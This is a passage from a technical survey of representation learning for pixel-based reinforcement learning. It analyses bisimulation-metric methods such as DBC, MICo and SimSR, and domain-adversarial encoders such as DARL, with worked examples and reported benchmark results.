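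A constant encoder makes $L_P$ zero, so only the reward loss prevents the encoder from collapsing to a constant. In a synthetic test environment, Gelada and colleagues found that the two losses competed, which kept training in poor local minima for a long time before the encoder learned a good representation.

They also relate the losses to the original bisimulation metric. If the reward term of the metric has weight $1-\gamma$, then

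$$d(x,y)\le\frac{(1-\gamma)K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert+2\left(L_R^\infty+\gamma L_P^\infty\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}\right).$$

The constants $K_R$ and $K_P$ limit how fast the models' predictions change with the vector, and $L_R^\infty$ and $L_P^\infty$ are the largest losses over all images and actions. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $K_R=K_P=1$, a transition error of 0.01 adds about 2 to the bound. Distances on this scale cannot exceed 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even a small error makes the bound uninformative. The theorem also requires $K_P<1/\gamma$, so in the model the distance between two nearby vectors can grow by at most about 1% per step. The dynamics of a walker about to lose its balance probably violate this limit.

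Even with perfect models, the bound guarantees only that images with nearby vectors behave similarly, so the encoder has not merged anything important. Images that behave identically can still have vectors that are far apart. For example, an encoder that kept the whole scene, including wall colour, would have zero loss if its models predicted everything correctly. Unlike this loss, DBC's also penalises vectors for being too far apart.

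### One round of DBC training

DBC adds a dynamics model $\hat P$ to SAC and repeats these steps:

1. The agent encodes the current image, takes an action and stores the transition in the replay buffer.
2. It draws a batch of 128 transitions and shuffles a copy of the batch, which gives each transition a random partner.
3. SAC updates the actor and the critic, and the critic's error also adjusts the encoder.
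4. The encoder takes a step on the bisimulation loss for the pairs.
5. The dynamics model takes a step on the squared error of its prediction of the next vector. This error adjusts the encoder too.

Writing $z$ for $\phi(x)$, the bisimulation loss for a pair of transitions $i$ and $j$ is

$$J(\phi)=\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

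Suppose the rewards are 0.8 and 0.5 and the model predicts next vectors that are 2 apart. The target distance is $0.3+0.99\times2=2.28$. If the current vectors are 3 apart, the loss is about 0.52, and a gradient step moves them closer together.

The bars over $z_i$ and $z_j$ mark stopped gradients, so the optimiser treats these vectors as constants. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by shifting the target instead of correcting the distance. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong describe the updates as an approximate version of the recursion that computes the exact metric, since each update moves the current distances towards a target built from the previous ones.

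The Wasserstein distance between two arbitrary distributions over 50-entry vectors would require solving a transport problem for every pair. DBC avoids this by having the dynamics model output a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It also uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared transport distances and then takes the square root. For two Gaussians this has a closed form:

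$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert_2^2+\big\lVert\Sigma_i^{1/2}-\Sigma_j^{1/2}\big\rVert_F^2,$$

where the last norm is the square root of the sum of the squared matrix entries. In one dimension, if the means differ by 0.3 and the standard deviations by 0.4, the distance is 0.5.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues update the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model in turn because a single combined loss was less stable. The encoder learns from the critic's error and from self-prediction as well as from the bisimulation loss, so a high score for DBC may not be due to the bisimulation loss.

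### Where the loss departs from the metric

The formula measures the distance between current vectors as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries ($L_1$), but it uses straight-line distance ($L_2$) between predicted means. If two vectors differ equally in all 50 entries, their $L_2$ distance is only about a seventh of their $L_1$ distance. In that case, future differences are weighted by about $\gamma/7$ instead of $\gamma$. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that existing proofs that a unique metric exists don't cover this mixture. They also report that the released code computes the reward differences and the distances between predicted vectors with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones.

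Using one stored action per image makes the loss push images somewhat apart even when they differ only in their background. The on-policy metric averages over the policy's actions before it compares two states, but the loss compares predictions for one action from each. Suppose the buffer contains the same pose in front of a red wall, where the walker bent its knee, and in front of a blue wall, where the walker straightened it. The predicted next vectors differ because the actions differ, so the target distance is positive even with a perfect dynamics model. More data does not remove this error, because the average distance over random pairs of actions is positive too. The effect should weaken as the policy becomes less random.

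### Circles, natural video and a motorway

The original experiments compared DBC with SLAC, DeepMDP, and two variants of DBC that replaced the bisimulation loss with image reconstruction or contrastive prediction. Each agent trained with ten random seeds per task. SLAC scored highest on plain backgrounds. When circles moved behind the robot, DBC's scores stayed about the same, while the other methods' scores, including SLAC's, began to fall. With Kinetics videos in the background, DBC did substantially better than the rest.

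Zhang, McAllister and colleagues examined what the encoder had learned by averaging the pixels of ten images with neighbouring vectors. The robot stayed sharp and the background blurred, so the images showed the same pose in front of different scenes. An autoencoder placed pairs of images like these far apart.

They also trained an agent with circles in the background, tested it on Kinetics videos without further training, and compared it with an agent that had trained on the videos. They concluded that DBC learns to ignore the background whatever it contains. But they did not test a competing method on the same switch from circles to videos, and none of the DeepMind Control comparisons includes plain SAC. The lack of a SAC baseline is a serious gap because SAC later coped well with grey video in tests by Luo and colleagues.

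The driving experiment, run in the CARLA simulator, does include plain SAC. The car must drive as far as it can along a figure-of-eight motorway in 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds, among 20 other vehicles. Five roof cameras give it a 300-degree view in an image of 84 by 420 pixels. The reward is the distance covered along the road, minus small penalties for steering and for the force of collisions. The table gives averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps.

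| Measure | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC drove farthest, but DeepMDP crashed less violently. The reward gives little incentive to avoid hard crashes, since it multiplies the collision impulse by only 0.0001. If the table reports the total impulse per episode, DBC's total crash penalty per episode was smaller than the reward for driving one metre.

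The driving was also very uneven, which the averages don't show. If a success means covering 100 metres, 76% of DBC's episodes ended before that point, so the other 24% must have averaged more than 400 metres to produce a mean of 179. With only three training seeds, a few good runs could account for much of the lead.

### Distances that grow without limit

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found two ways in which DBC's distances can go wrong, one of which is unlimited growth. The true metric cannot grow this way. Let $c_R$ and $c_T$ be the weights of the reward and transition terms, and let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states. The reward term is at most $c_R(R_{\max}-R_{\min})$. The transition term is at most $c_T D$, because no probability has to travel farther than $D$. Therefore $D\le c_R(R_{\max}-R_{\min})+c_T D$, which gives

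$$D\le\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}(R_{\max}-R_{\min}).$$

DBC sets $c_R=1$ and $c_T=\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 100.

This argument assumes that every next state belongs to the same set as the current states. A learned dynamics model can break this assumption by predicting vectors outside the region the encoder uses. If its predictions are always 5% farther apart than the current vectors, each round of the recursion multiplies distances by $0.99\times1.05\approx1.04$, so they double about every 18 rounds, even if all the rewards are the same.

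The remedy is to shorten any vector, from the encoder or the dynamics model, whose length exceeds half the limit:

$$\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\le\frac{c_R(R_{\max}-R_{\min})}{2(1-c_T)}.$$

In the example the maximum length is 50, and two vectors of length 50 are at most 100 apart.

The explosion occurred in practice on a version of CartPole with rare rewards and numerical inputs. DBC's vectors grew until training diverged, while the agent with the limit stayed stable and reached the maximum return. In Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's image experiments, the encoder ends in a normalisation layer, which probably restrains the size of its vectors even without the limit.

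### Distances that shrink to zero

The second failure occurs when a policy never earns a reward. As Liao and colleagues object, on-policy distances are then all zero. An encoder can therefore fit them perfectly by giving every image the same vector.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong derive the size of the effect for deterministic transitions. Draw two states at random from those the policy visits in the long run. Let $\mu_r$ be the average difference between their rewards and $\mu_d$ their average distance. For each pair,

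$$d^\pi(x,y)=c_R|r_x^\pi-r_y^\pi|+c_T\,d^\pi(x',y').$$

The next states have the same long-run distribution as the current ones, so the average of $d^\pi(x',y')$ is also $\mu_d$. Averaging both sides gives $\mu_d=c_R\mu_r+c_T\mu_d$, and hence

$$\mu_d=\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\,\mu_r.$$

The table applies this formula to a task where the reward is always 0 or 1, with $c_R=1$ and $c_T=0.99$.

| Share of steps with reward 1 | Average reward difference | Average distance |
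|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1% | 0.0198 | 1.98 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 |

In training runs with $c_T=0.5$, the measured ratio of the two averages settled at the value the formula predicts.

On-policy distances also shrink to zero when an agent always succeeds, for example by balancing a pole perfectly and earning 1 at every step, just as they do when it always fails. Collapse does the most harm early in training, because an agent that cannot tell states apart is unlikely to find the reward that would separate them. It also weakens the convergence proof for DBC, which assumes that the policy keeps improving, because a policy that relies on a collapsed encoder may not improve at all.

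### Curiosity and action prediction

Limiting the length of the vectors does not prevent collapse, so Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add two further training signals. One is a curiosity reward for reaching states that the dynamics model predicts badly:

$$r_I=\min\left(r_{\max},\ \frac{\eta_r}{2n}\big\lVert\hat z'-\phi(x')\big\rVert_2^2\right),$$

where $\hat z'$ is the predicted next vector, $n$ is its number of entries, $\eta_r$ is a weight and $r_{\max}$ is a cap. It creates differences in reward before the agent has found any real ones, and it should fade as the model improves. The other signal is an inverse dynamics loss. A small network has to work out from $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ which action the agent took, so the encoder must keep whatever reveals the action but can still drop a passing cloud.

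Their sparse CartPole task rewards the agent only while the pole is within 0.12 degrees of vertical, 1% of the usual range. They append random numbers to the four state variables to imitate distractors. Without this noise, SAC solved the task and DBC failed, but limiting DBC's vectors was enough to bring it up to SAC's level. With noise, SAC failed too, but DBC with both the limit and the curiosity reward succeeded. On a mountain-car task with rare rewards, no method learned without the curiosity reward, and DBC with that reward but no limit was unstable. Adding inverse dynamics made learning on this task faster and steadier.

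They then tested the full combination of remedies on two DeepMind Control tasks from pixels, with five seeds each. On Cheetah Run, the combination did much better than DBC both with and without video behind the robot. Compared with SAC, it scored slightly lower on the plain background and learned somewhat faster with video. On a sparse version of cartpole swing-up with video, DBC made no progress, even though it was designed to ignore such distractors. SAC, which has no special mechanism for ignoring them, did learn, but later than the combination. Since the pixel tests used all the remedies together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

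A simpler change, setting both $c_R$ and $c_T$ to 0.5, also made DBC much more stable on sparse CartPole without any other remedy. One reason may be that a shorter horizon amplifies mistakes less. Errors in the dynamics model can change the metric by up to $2c_T/(1-c_T)$ times their size, which is 198 times for $c_T=0.99$ but only 2 times for $c_T=0.5$. The drawback is that with $c_T=0.5$, a reward ten steps away contributes about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, so the encoder must rely on the critic's loss to keep long-term information.

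### MICo, SimSR and RAP

Later methods change the distance itself. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, replace the Wasserstein distance with an average over independent draws of the next states:

$$U^\pi(x,y)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^\pi(x',y')\big]+\big|r^\pi_x-r^\pi_y\big|.$$

Here $x'$ and $y'$ are the states that follow $x$ and $y$ under policy $\pi$. Like the distance of Liao and colleagues, this distance is a value function for two copies of the environment, so an agent can learn it from stored pairs of transitions without a dynamics model or an assumption of Gaussian noise. Castro and colleagues prove that the learned distances converge to the exact ones if they are stored in a table instead of computed by a network, rewards depend only on the state, and the agent keeps updating every pair.

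The two distances also share a drawback, which is that a state with a random future is at a positive distance from itself. MICo deals with this by splitting the distance into two parts:

$$U_\phi(x,y)=\frac{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2^2+\lVert\phi(y)\rVert_2^2}{2}+\beta\,\theta\big(\phi(x),\phi(y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors and $\beta$ is 0.1 in the main experiments. For an image paired with itself the angle is zero, so the squared length of its vector represents its self-distance. Now take the same pose in front of a red and a blue wall, with a policy that ignores the wall. The distance between the two images equals the self-distance of each, so the angle between their vectors should be zero. MICo can thus give both images the same vector even though the policy is random, which DBC's loss discourages.

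The split has drawbacks of its own. The difference in value between two states is at most $U^\pi$, but it can exceed the part of $U^\pi$ that the angle represents. Castro and colleagues give an example with two states whose values are about 1.8 and 0. Their distance is 1.82, of which only 1.29 remains after subtracting half of each self-distance. In randomly generated MDPs, the remaining part was still an upper bound on the value difference on average. The formula also restricts what the network can represent. An angle is at most $\pi$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the angle term cannot exceed 0.31. In a deterministic task with a deterministic policy, all self-distances are zero, and the network can then fit a distance of 1 only by making the vectors longer than they should be.

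Adding the MICo loss improved five agents on a set of 60 Atari games. SAC with the MICo loss performed best on twelve DeepMind Control tasks from pixels. Replacing DBC's own loss with MICo's raised DBC to the level of plain SAC, which suggests that the original loss had hurt its performance. These tests used ordinary backgrounds and an encoder trained partly by reconstruction, so they are evidence of better learning but not of robustness to distractors.

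SimSR, which Zang, Li and Wang introduced in 2022, keeps the independent draws but measures distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between vectors. It scales all vectors to length 1 and draws the next vectors from a learned dynamics model. The distances cannot explode because they never exceed 2. But the bisimulation metric can reach 100 for $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, so SimSR cannot reproduce large distances unless the rewards are scaled down. It also cannot represent a nonzero self-distance, since the cosine distance from a vector to itself is always zero.

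RAP, a 2022 method by Chen and Pan, corrects the reward term. The on-policy metric compares expected rewards, but an agent observes only individual ones, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_x-r_y)^2\big]=(r_x^\pi-r_y^\pi)^2+\mathrm{Var}(r_x)+\mathrm{Var}(r_y)$$

for independent samples. Suppose that a random policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability from the same pose in front of either wall. The expected rewards are equal, but the average squared difference between samples is 0.5, all of it from the two variances. RAP removes these variances, so chance differences in reward do not separate the images. This does nothing to create a difference where rewards are always zero.

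### Predicted rewards for sparse tasks

A recent remedy for collapse adds variance to the reward term. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict a Gaussian distribution of reward for each image and action. Their metric replaces the difference between observed rewards with the difference between samples from two of these distributions. The predictor's standard deviation $\sigma$ has a fixed minimum, so the samples differ even if every real reward is zero.

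Two independent samples with the same mean differ by $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ on average. Liang and colleagues prove that the expected distance between states without reward is therefore positive, and at most

$$\frac{c_R}{1-c_T}\cdot\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

For $\sigma=0.1$, $c_R=1$ and $c_T=0.99$, this is about 11.

If $\sigma$ is the same everywhere and the predicted means are all zero, the noise adds the same amount to the distance between any two images. It separates red and blue images of the same pose as much as it separates images of standing and falling. The distances stay positive, so the vectors don't merge, but the encoder gets no information about which differences matter.

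The predicted means probably help more. Liang and colleagues train the predictor on the discounted sum of rewards over several steps, so an image from shortly before a success gets a higher prediction than one from a hopeless position. This training target conflicts with their proof that the distance bounds differences in value, because the proof assumes that the average prediction equals the immediate reward.

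The method also rewards exploration by giving the agent a bonus for increases in the distance between its state and an average of the current batch. Such a bonus would leave the optimal policy unchanged if the average were fixed, but here the average and the encoder both change during training.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, using image inputs, sparse rewards and three seeds. The table gives the best success rate each method reached. ICM is an agent with a curiosity reward and an inverse dynamics model.

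| Task | Predictive bisimulation | RAP | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out of hole | 93% | 50% | 76% |
| Pick and place | 98% | 78% | 96% |
| Push back | 98% | 65% | 0% |
| Close box | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Pull with stick | 88% | 63% | 72% |
| Push coffee mug | 92% | 79% | 87% |

Part of the lead comes from the exploration bonus. In a separate test without the bonus, predicted rewards still did better than observed ones on most of the three tasks, so the change to the metric appears to help by itself. Liang and colleagues describe the images as visually distracting but do not report tests on new backgrounds. Their results support using predicted rewards to learn from rare successes, but do not show whether the added noise makes an encoder more sensitive to scenery.

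## Training an encoder to hide which background it saw

Bisimulation losses depend on differences in reward, so they give an encoder little guidance when rewards are rare. Domain-adversarial training instead labels each image with the environment it came from, and these labels are available from the first step. A classifier learns to predict the label from the encoder's vector, while the encoder learns to make the prediction harder. If a walker trains in front of a blue wall and a red one, the encoder succeeds when its vectors no longer reveal the wall's colour.

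### The domain classifier and gradient reversal

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the method for image recognition. The network was trained on labelled images from a source domain, such as computer renderings, and unlabelled images from a target domain, such as photographs. It was trained to use features that look the same in both domains, so that what it learned from the renderings would also work on the photographs.

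The domain classifier $C$ takes the vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs a probability for each environment. Its loss is $L_D=-\ln C_e(\phi(x))$, where $e$ is the correct environment. If $L$ is the loss for the main task, a training step of size $\mu$ changes the classifier's weights $\theta_C$ and the encoder's weights $\theta_\phi$ as follows:

$$\theta_C\leftarrow\theta_C-\mu\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial\theta_C},\qquad \theta_\phi\leftarrow\theta_\phi-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_\phi}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial\theta_\phi}\right).$$

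The classifier reduces its loss as usual. The minus sign in front of $\lambda$ makes the encoder increase that loss while still reducing the loss for the main task.

Ganin and Lempitsky implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the classifier. The layer passes vectors forward unchanged, but it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. For example, suppose that increasing one entry of the vector would reduce the classifier's loss at a rate of 0.2. Ordinary training would increase that entry, but the reversed gradient makes the encoder decrease it. (Nonlinear MISA's classifier plays a similar role, but there the encoder maximises the entropy of the classifier's output.)

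### What happens at equilibrium

For two equally common environments whose vectors have distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$, the best possible classifier has an average loss of

$$\ln 2-\mathrm{JS}(p_1,p_2).$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2$ for distributions that do not overlap. To maximise this loss, the encoder must make the two distributions identical, and the classifier then does no better than chance.

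Identical distributions do not guarantee that a pose gets the same vector in front of both walls. If standing and fallen walkers are equally common, an encoder could give standing walkers in front of the blue wall the same vectors as fallen walkers in front of the red one, and the classifier would still do no better than chance. Only the main task's loss can prevent this mix-up.

Training may also circle the equilibrium without settling there. Suppose the encoder outputs wall colour multiplied by a weight $w$, and the classifier multiplies that output by $u$. While both are positive, the classifier is right and the reversed gradient lowers $w$. But $u$ is still positive when $w$ reaches zero, so $w$ keeps falling below zero. The vector then encodes the colour with the opposite sign, and the classifier does worse than guessing until $u$ changes sign too. Low classifier accuracy during training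 can therefore mean that the classifier is out of date and the colour is still in the vector.

### Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (DARL), added a domain classifier to SAC. Unlike Ganin and Lempitsky's domain-adaptation network, which trains on unlabelled images from the domain where it will be used, DARL does not train on its test backgrounds. It trains on several other backgrounds, with rewards from all of them. The hope is that an encoder that hides which of these it saw will also ignore new ones.

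DARL stacks three frames and crops them at random before encoding them. Four convolutional layers and a final linear layer produce a vector with 50 entries, which goes to SAC's actor and critic and to the classifier. The classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 100 units, predicts which of the four training backgrounds is in the image. The encoder, critic and classifier train together on

$$L_Q+\beta L_D,$$

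where $L_Q$ is the critic's squared error and $\beta$ weights the classifier's loss. The reversal layer flips the gradient of $L_D$ before it reaches the encoder.

An untrained classifier sends back mostly noise, so Li and colleagues increase the reversal strength gradually:

$$\lambda=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1,$$

where $p$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first million environment steps. This gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.05 after 10,000 steps, 0.46 after 100,000 and 0.99 after 500,000. The encoder can thus start learning the task before the pressure to hide the background becomes strong.

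### DARL on new backgrounds

Li and colleagues tested DARL on four DeepMind Control tasks, with three random seeds for each. The agents trained with four still images as backgrounds and were tested on two others with different colours and line shapes. On the new backgrounds, DARL scored higher than SAC with random crops on all four tasks. It also beat DrQ, which averages value estimates over several altered copies of each image. On some tasks, it also did better on the training backgrounds.

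The comparison with SAC is informative because DARL is the same agent with a classifier attached. Both use random crops, so the crops cannot explain the difference. (Li and colleagues also reran DBC, but could not get good results from it on some tasks.)

They then tested the same agents, without further training, against six moving backgrounds. Four were videos from an earlier study, one showed bouncing coloured balls and one was a driving video from Kinetics. SAC's scores fell more sharply than DARL's and varied more between backgrounds. In their respective furthest test environments on Cheetah Run, SAC lost 74.1% of its training score and DARL lost 23.5%.

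"Furthest" refers to the distance between an agent's average vector in the test environment and its average vector in training. Each agent has its own encoder, so the two percentages may come from different videos. Li and colleagues also give such figures only for Cheetah Run. Still, a gap this large probably reflects a real difference, and going from still images to video is a demanding test.

### When the classifier becomes too good

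Gradient reversal can fail if the classifier learns much faster than the encoder. If the classifier gives the correct background a probability of 0.999, the gradient of its loss with respect to that background's logit is $0.999-1=-0.001$. The encoder then receives almost no signal, although its vectors reveal the background almost perfectly.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, acknowledge that this can happen early in training, when the domains look very different. The survey *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) also describes gradient reversal as vulnerable to vanishing gradients. One remedy, borrowed from generative adversarial networks (GANs), is to give the encoder its own loss, which is lowest when the classifier assigns equal probability to every background. With four backgrounds, the same gradient becomes $0.999-0.25=0.749$,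 which is large enough to learn from.

Li and colleagues compared the two losses in DARL. The GAN-like loss also improved scores on new backgrounds, but slightly less than gradient reversal did and with slightly more variation. It needs separate updates for the encoder and the classifier, which raised the time per training episode from 23.4 to 30.3 seconds. Plain SAC took 20.4 seconds. Vanishing gradients were apparently not a serious problem in these tasks, perhaps because the classifier is small and trains alongside the encoder from the start.

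### Variants that use other data

DARL needs at least two training backgrounds and a label for every image. A simulator provides the labels automatically. For a robot that moves through a house as the daylight changes, someone must decide where one environment ends and the next begins. The choice matters because the classifier only penalises features that differ between labels. If one label covers a whole day, the encoder can record the time of day without penalty.

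**Images from the new environment.** Wasserstein Adversarial Proximal Policy Optimization (WAPPO), from Roy and Konidaris (2020), in *Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion*, trains in one environment and also uses a collection of images from the environment where the agent will work. It doesn't need rewards from there, or images that match the training images pose by pose. WAPPO replaces the domain classifier with a critic $f$ that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of vectors:

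$$W=\max_f\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(\phi(x_{\text{source}}))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(\phi(x_{\text{target}}))\big]\Big).$$

The output of $f$ may change by at most 1 per unit of distance between vectors. Suppose a red wall shifts every vector by 0.5, so that the red and blue vectors do not overlap. If the encoder reduces the shift to 0.1 and the two sets still don't overlap, the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The encoder therefore gets a useful gradient even when the environments are easy to tell apart. Roy and Konidaris report better transfer than earlier methods on cartpole with altered colours and on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels.

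**Two renderings of the same state.** Robust Domain Randomization, by Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, has no classifier. The agent learns its task in front of one background, and the simulator renders each state $x$ again with a random change, giving $\tilde x$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\rVert_2^2.$$

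This compares individual images of the same pose, so it cannot match standing walkers with fallen ones.

In a cartpole task with ten seeds, Slaoui and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on randomly coloured backgrounds. When the colours came from an eighth of the possible range, the ordinary agent learned more slowly. With half the range, its final performance was worse too. The regularised agent learned about as fast as one that saw only a white background, and its scores stayed high across colours. In a car-racing task with the full range of colours, the ordinary agent failed to learn, while the regularised one learned the task and drove well with new colours.

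Slaoui and colleagues also bound the difference in return between two renderings. Unlike the bound by Lyu and colleagues, theirs accounts for the agent reaching different states after it takes different actions. This makes the bound very loose. With rewards between -1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, returns can differ by at most 200. If changing the background shifts the policy's action probabilities by at most 1%, the bound is still about 127.

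Roy and Konidaris object that pairs of matching images are unlikely to occur by chance in complex visual tasks, and that minimising the distance between unmatched images would merge different states. This objection is strong for real camera images but not for a simulator, which can render the same state twice. Image augmentation can also produce pairs without a simulator. *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alters each image once weakly and once strongly, and trains the encoder against a discriminator that learns to distinguish the two versions. The method needs no environment labels, but it covers only the kinds of change the augmentations imitate.

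*Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ahn and Park, 2022) uses an adversarial generator to create new styles from the training images alone, without environment labels. The generator changes the mean and spread of each channel in the encoder's feature maps, because these statistics mostly reflect colour and texture. It learns to change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible, while the policy learns to keep them the same.

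On eight Procgen games, this agent had an average rank of 2.9, the best of eight methods and just ahead of a data augmentation method at 3.1. DARL, which Lee and colleagues reran, averaged 4.5, and the agent without any of these additions averaged 4.9. Each result averages only three runs, and many of the differences between methods are smaller than the variation between runs.

The style-agnostic agent ranked first overall on the Distracting Control Suite, but its scores were low. On the walker task with moderate distractors, it scored 139 out of 1,000, compared with 96 for SAC and 126 for DrQ. On clean images it scored only 325, while DrQ scored 930. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra losses may hurt performance on clean images. But their plain SAC scored only 373, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the SAC agent they built on.

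### When hiding the environment means erasing posture

Suppose the walker is upright in 80% of the images from one environment and 20% of those from another. Even if the encoder ignores the background and records only posture, a classifier can identify the environment with 80% accuracy by guessing the first when the walker is upright and the second when it is not. To reduce this accuracy to 50%, the encoder must also erase or scramble the information about posture, which the agent needs in order to walk.

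The best classifier's average loss is about 0.50 if the vector reveals posture and 0.69 if it reveals nothing, so the encoder can gain 0.19, multiplied by the adversarial weight, by erasing posture. In DARL the critic's error opposes this, because the critic needs posture to predict rewards in both environments. The outcome depends on the weights, and a strong adversary can make the encoder record posture less precisely.

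The danger is greater in domain adaptation, where the target domain provides no labels or rewards. Suppose the main task is to predict whether the walker is upright, and the vectors have the same distribution in both environments. Any predictor then predicts "upright" equally often in both. If it makes no mistakes in the first environment, where the walker is upright in 80% of the images, it also predicts "upright" for 80% of the images in the second. The walker is upright in only 20% of the second environment's images, so the predictor is wrong on at least 60% of them.

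*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) states a general version of this result. If the representation is fully invariant and the source error is zero, the target error exceeds half the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two label distributions. In the walker example, this lower bound is about 10%, much less than the error from the direct count, but the theorem holds for any labels and any algorithm.

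This seems to contradict the theory behind gradient reversal. Leaving out terms for sampling error, the bound that Ganin and Lempitsky use is

$$\varepsilon_T\le\varepsilon_S+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\beta,$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are a predictor's errors in the source and target domains. The term $d(S,T)$ measures how different the two sets of vectors look to a family of classifiers, and $\beta$ is the combined error of the best single predictor for both domains. Ordinary training reduces $\varepsilon_S$ and the adversary reduces $d$. Neither controls $\beta$, which depends on the encoder.

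*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example of how much damage this can do. Source points are spread evenly between -1 and 0, and those above -0.5 have the label 1. Target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have the label 1. The rule "answer 1 between -0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both domains, so $\beta=0$. An encoder that adds 1 to the source points and subtracts 1 from the target points spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, but with opposite labels. At each encoded point, any predictor is wrong in one of the two domains, so $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 as $d$ falls to 0.

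*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the same trade-off in general terms. Discarding information from a representation cannot lower this joint error, so invariance helps only if its benefit outweighs any increase. In practice, nobody can guarantee this without target labels.

An agent has some protection that a fixed dataset lacks, because its behaviour affects how often each posture occurs. If all environments have the same dynamics and starting states, and the policy ignores the background, the walker is upright equally often in all of them and the conflict disappears. The conflict is most likely to arise early in training, when falls may happen to be more common in front of one background. DARL's weak early reversal may also help for this reason. Data from different demonstrators or robots lack this protection.

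### Balancing, conditioning and pairing

One way to protect posture is to balance the classifier's training batches. In the first environment, each upright image gets a weight of 0.625 and each fallen one a weight of 2.5, and the second environment uses the reverse. Each posture then makes up half the weighted data in both environments, so posture no longer helps the classifier. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues likewise recommend aligning the label distributions as well as the representations. But calculating the weights requires knowing the posture in each image, and no weight can balance a posture that never occurs in one environment. Balancing also would not fix Zhao and colleagues' one-dimensional example, because each label already makes up half of each domain.

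Conditional alignment compares only images with the same label or state. Upright walkers in front of the blue wall should have the same distribution of vectors as upright walkers in front of the red one, and likewise for fallen walkers. A simple approximation gives the classifier the true posture as an extra input. The classifier can still reach 80% accuracy, but the encoder can't lower this by erasing posture, because the classifier already has it. The encoder gains only by removing other clues, such as the wall. In the one-dimensional example, conditional alignment would rule out the harmful encoder, but it would need labels from the target domain.

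Paired images avoid the problem without state labels. Robust Domain Randomization compares two renderings of the same state, and the self-predictive method compares two versions of the same image, so every posture is equally common on both sides of the comparison.

### Robot models in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work applies domain-adversarial training to vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations, so the results are evidence about the adversary's effect on image encoders rather than about reinforcement learning.

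Several groups use gradient reversal to combine recordings of people with recordings of robots. *In-N-On* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that after ordinary training, a small classifier could tell human data from robot data with 100% accuracy, but after training with gradient reversal, its accuracy was close to chance. The effect on behaviour is less clear. In a pouring task with only one robot demonstration, successes rose from 3 to 5 out of 20, which could easily be luck.

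*AdvDex* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains for robot hands. Adding the adversary raised the success rate from 15% to 50% with unseen objects and from 30% to 60% in an unseen environment, with 20 trials per task. The average over five familiar tasks rose from 60% to 73%. AdvDex conditions its classifier on the hand's joint readings, supplied along with the image representation, to try to leave only differences in appearance for the encoder to remove. However, if the joint readings alone reveal whose hand it is, the classifier can ignore the image, and the image encoder then learns little from the reversed gradient.

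Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, examined when alignment helps by combining 50 real demonstrations per task with about 3,000 simulated ones and varying the weight of the real data. In simulated tests, an adversarial loss helped when the weights were balanced but hurt when one domain dominated. The table shows average successes out of 30 on three real-robot tasks.

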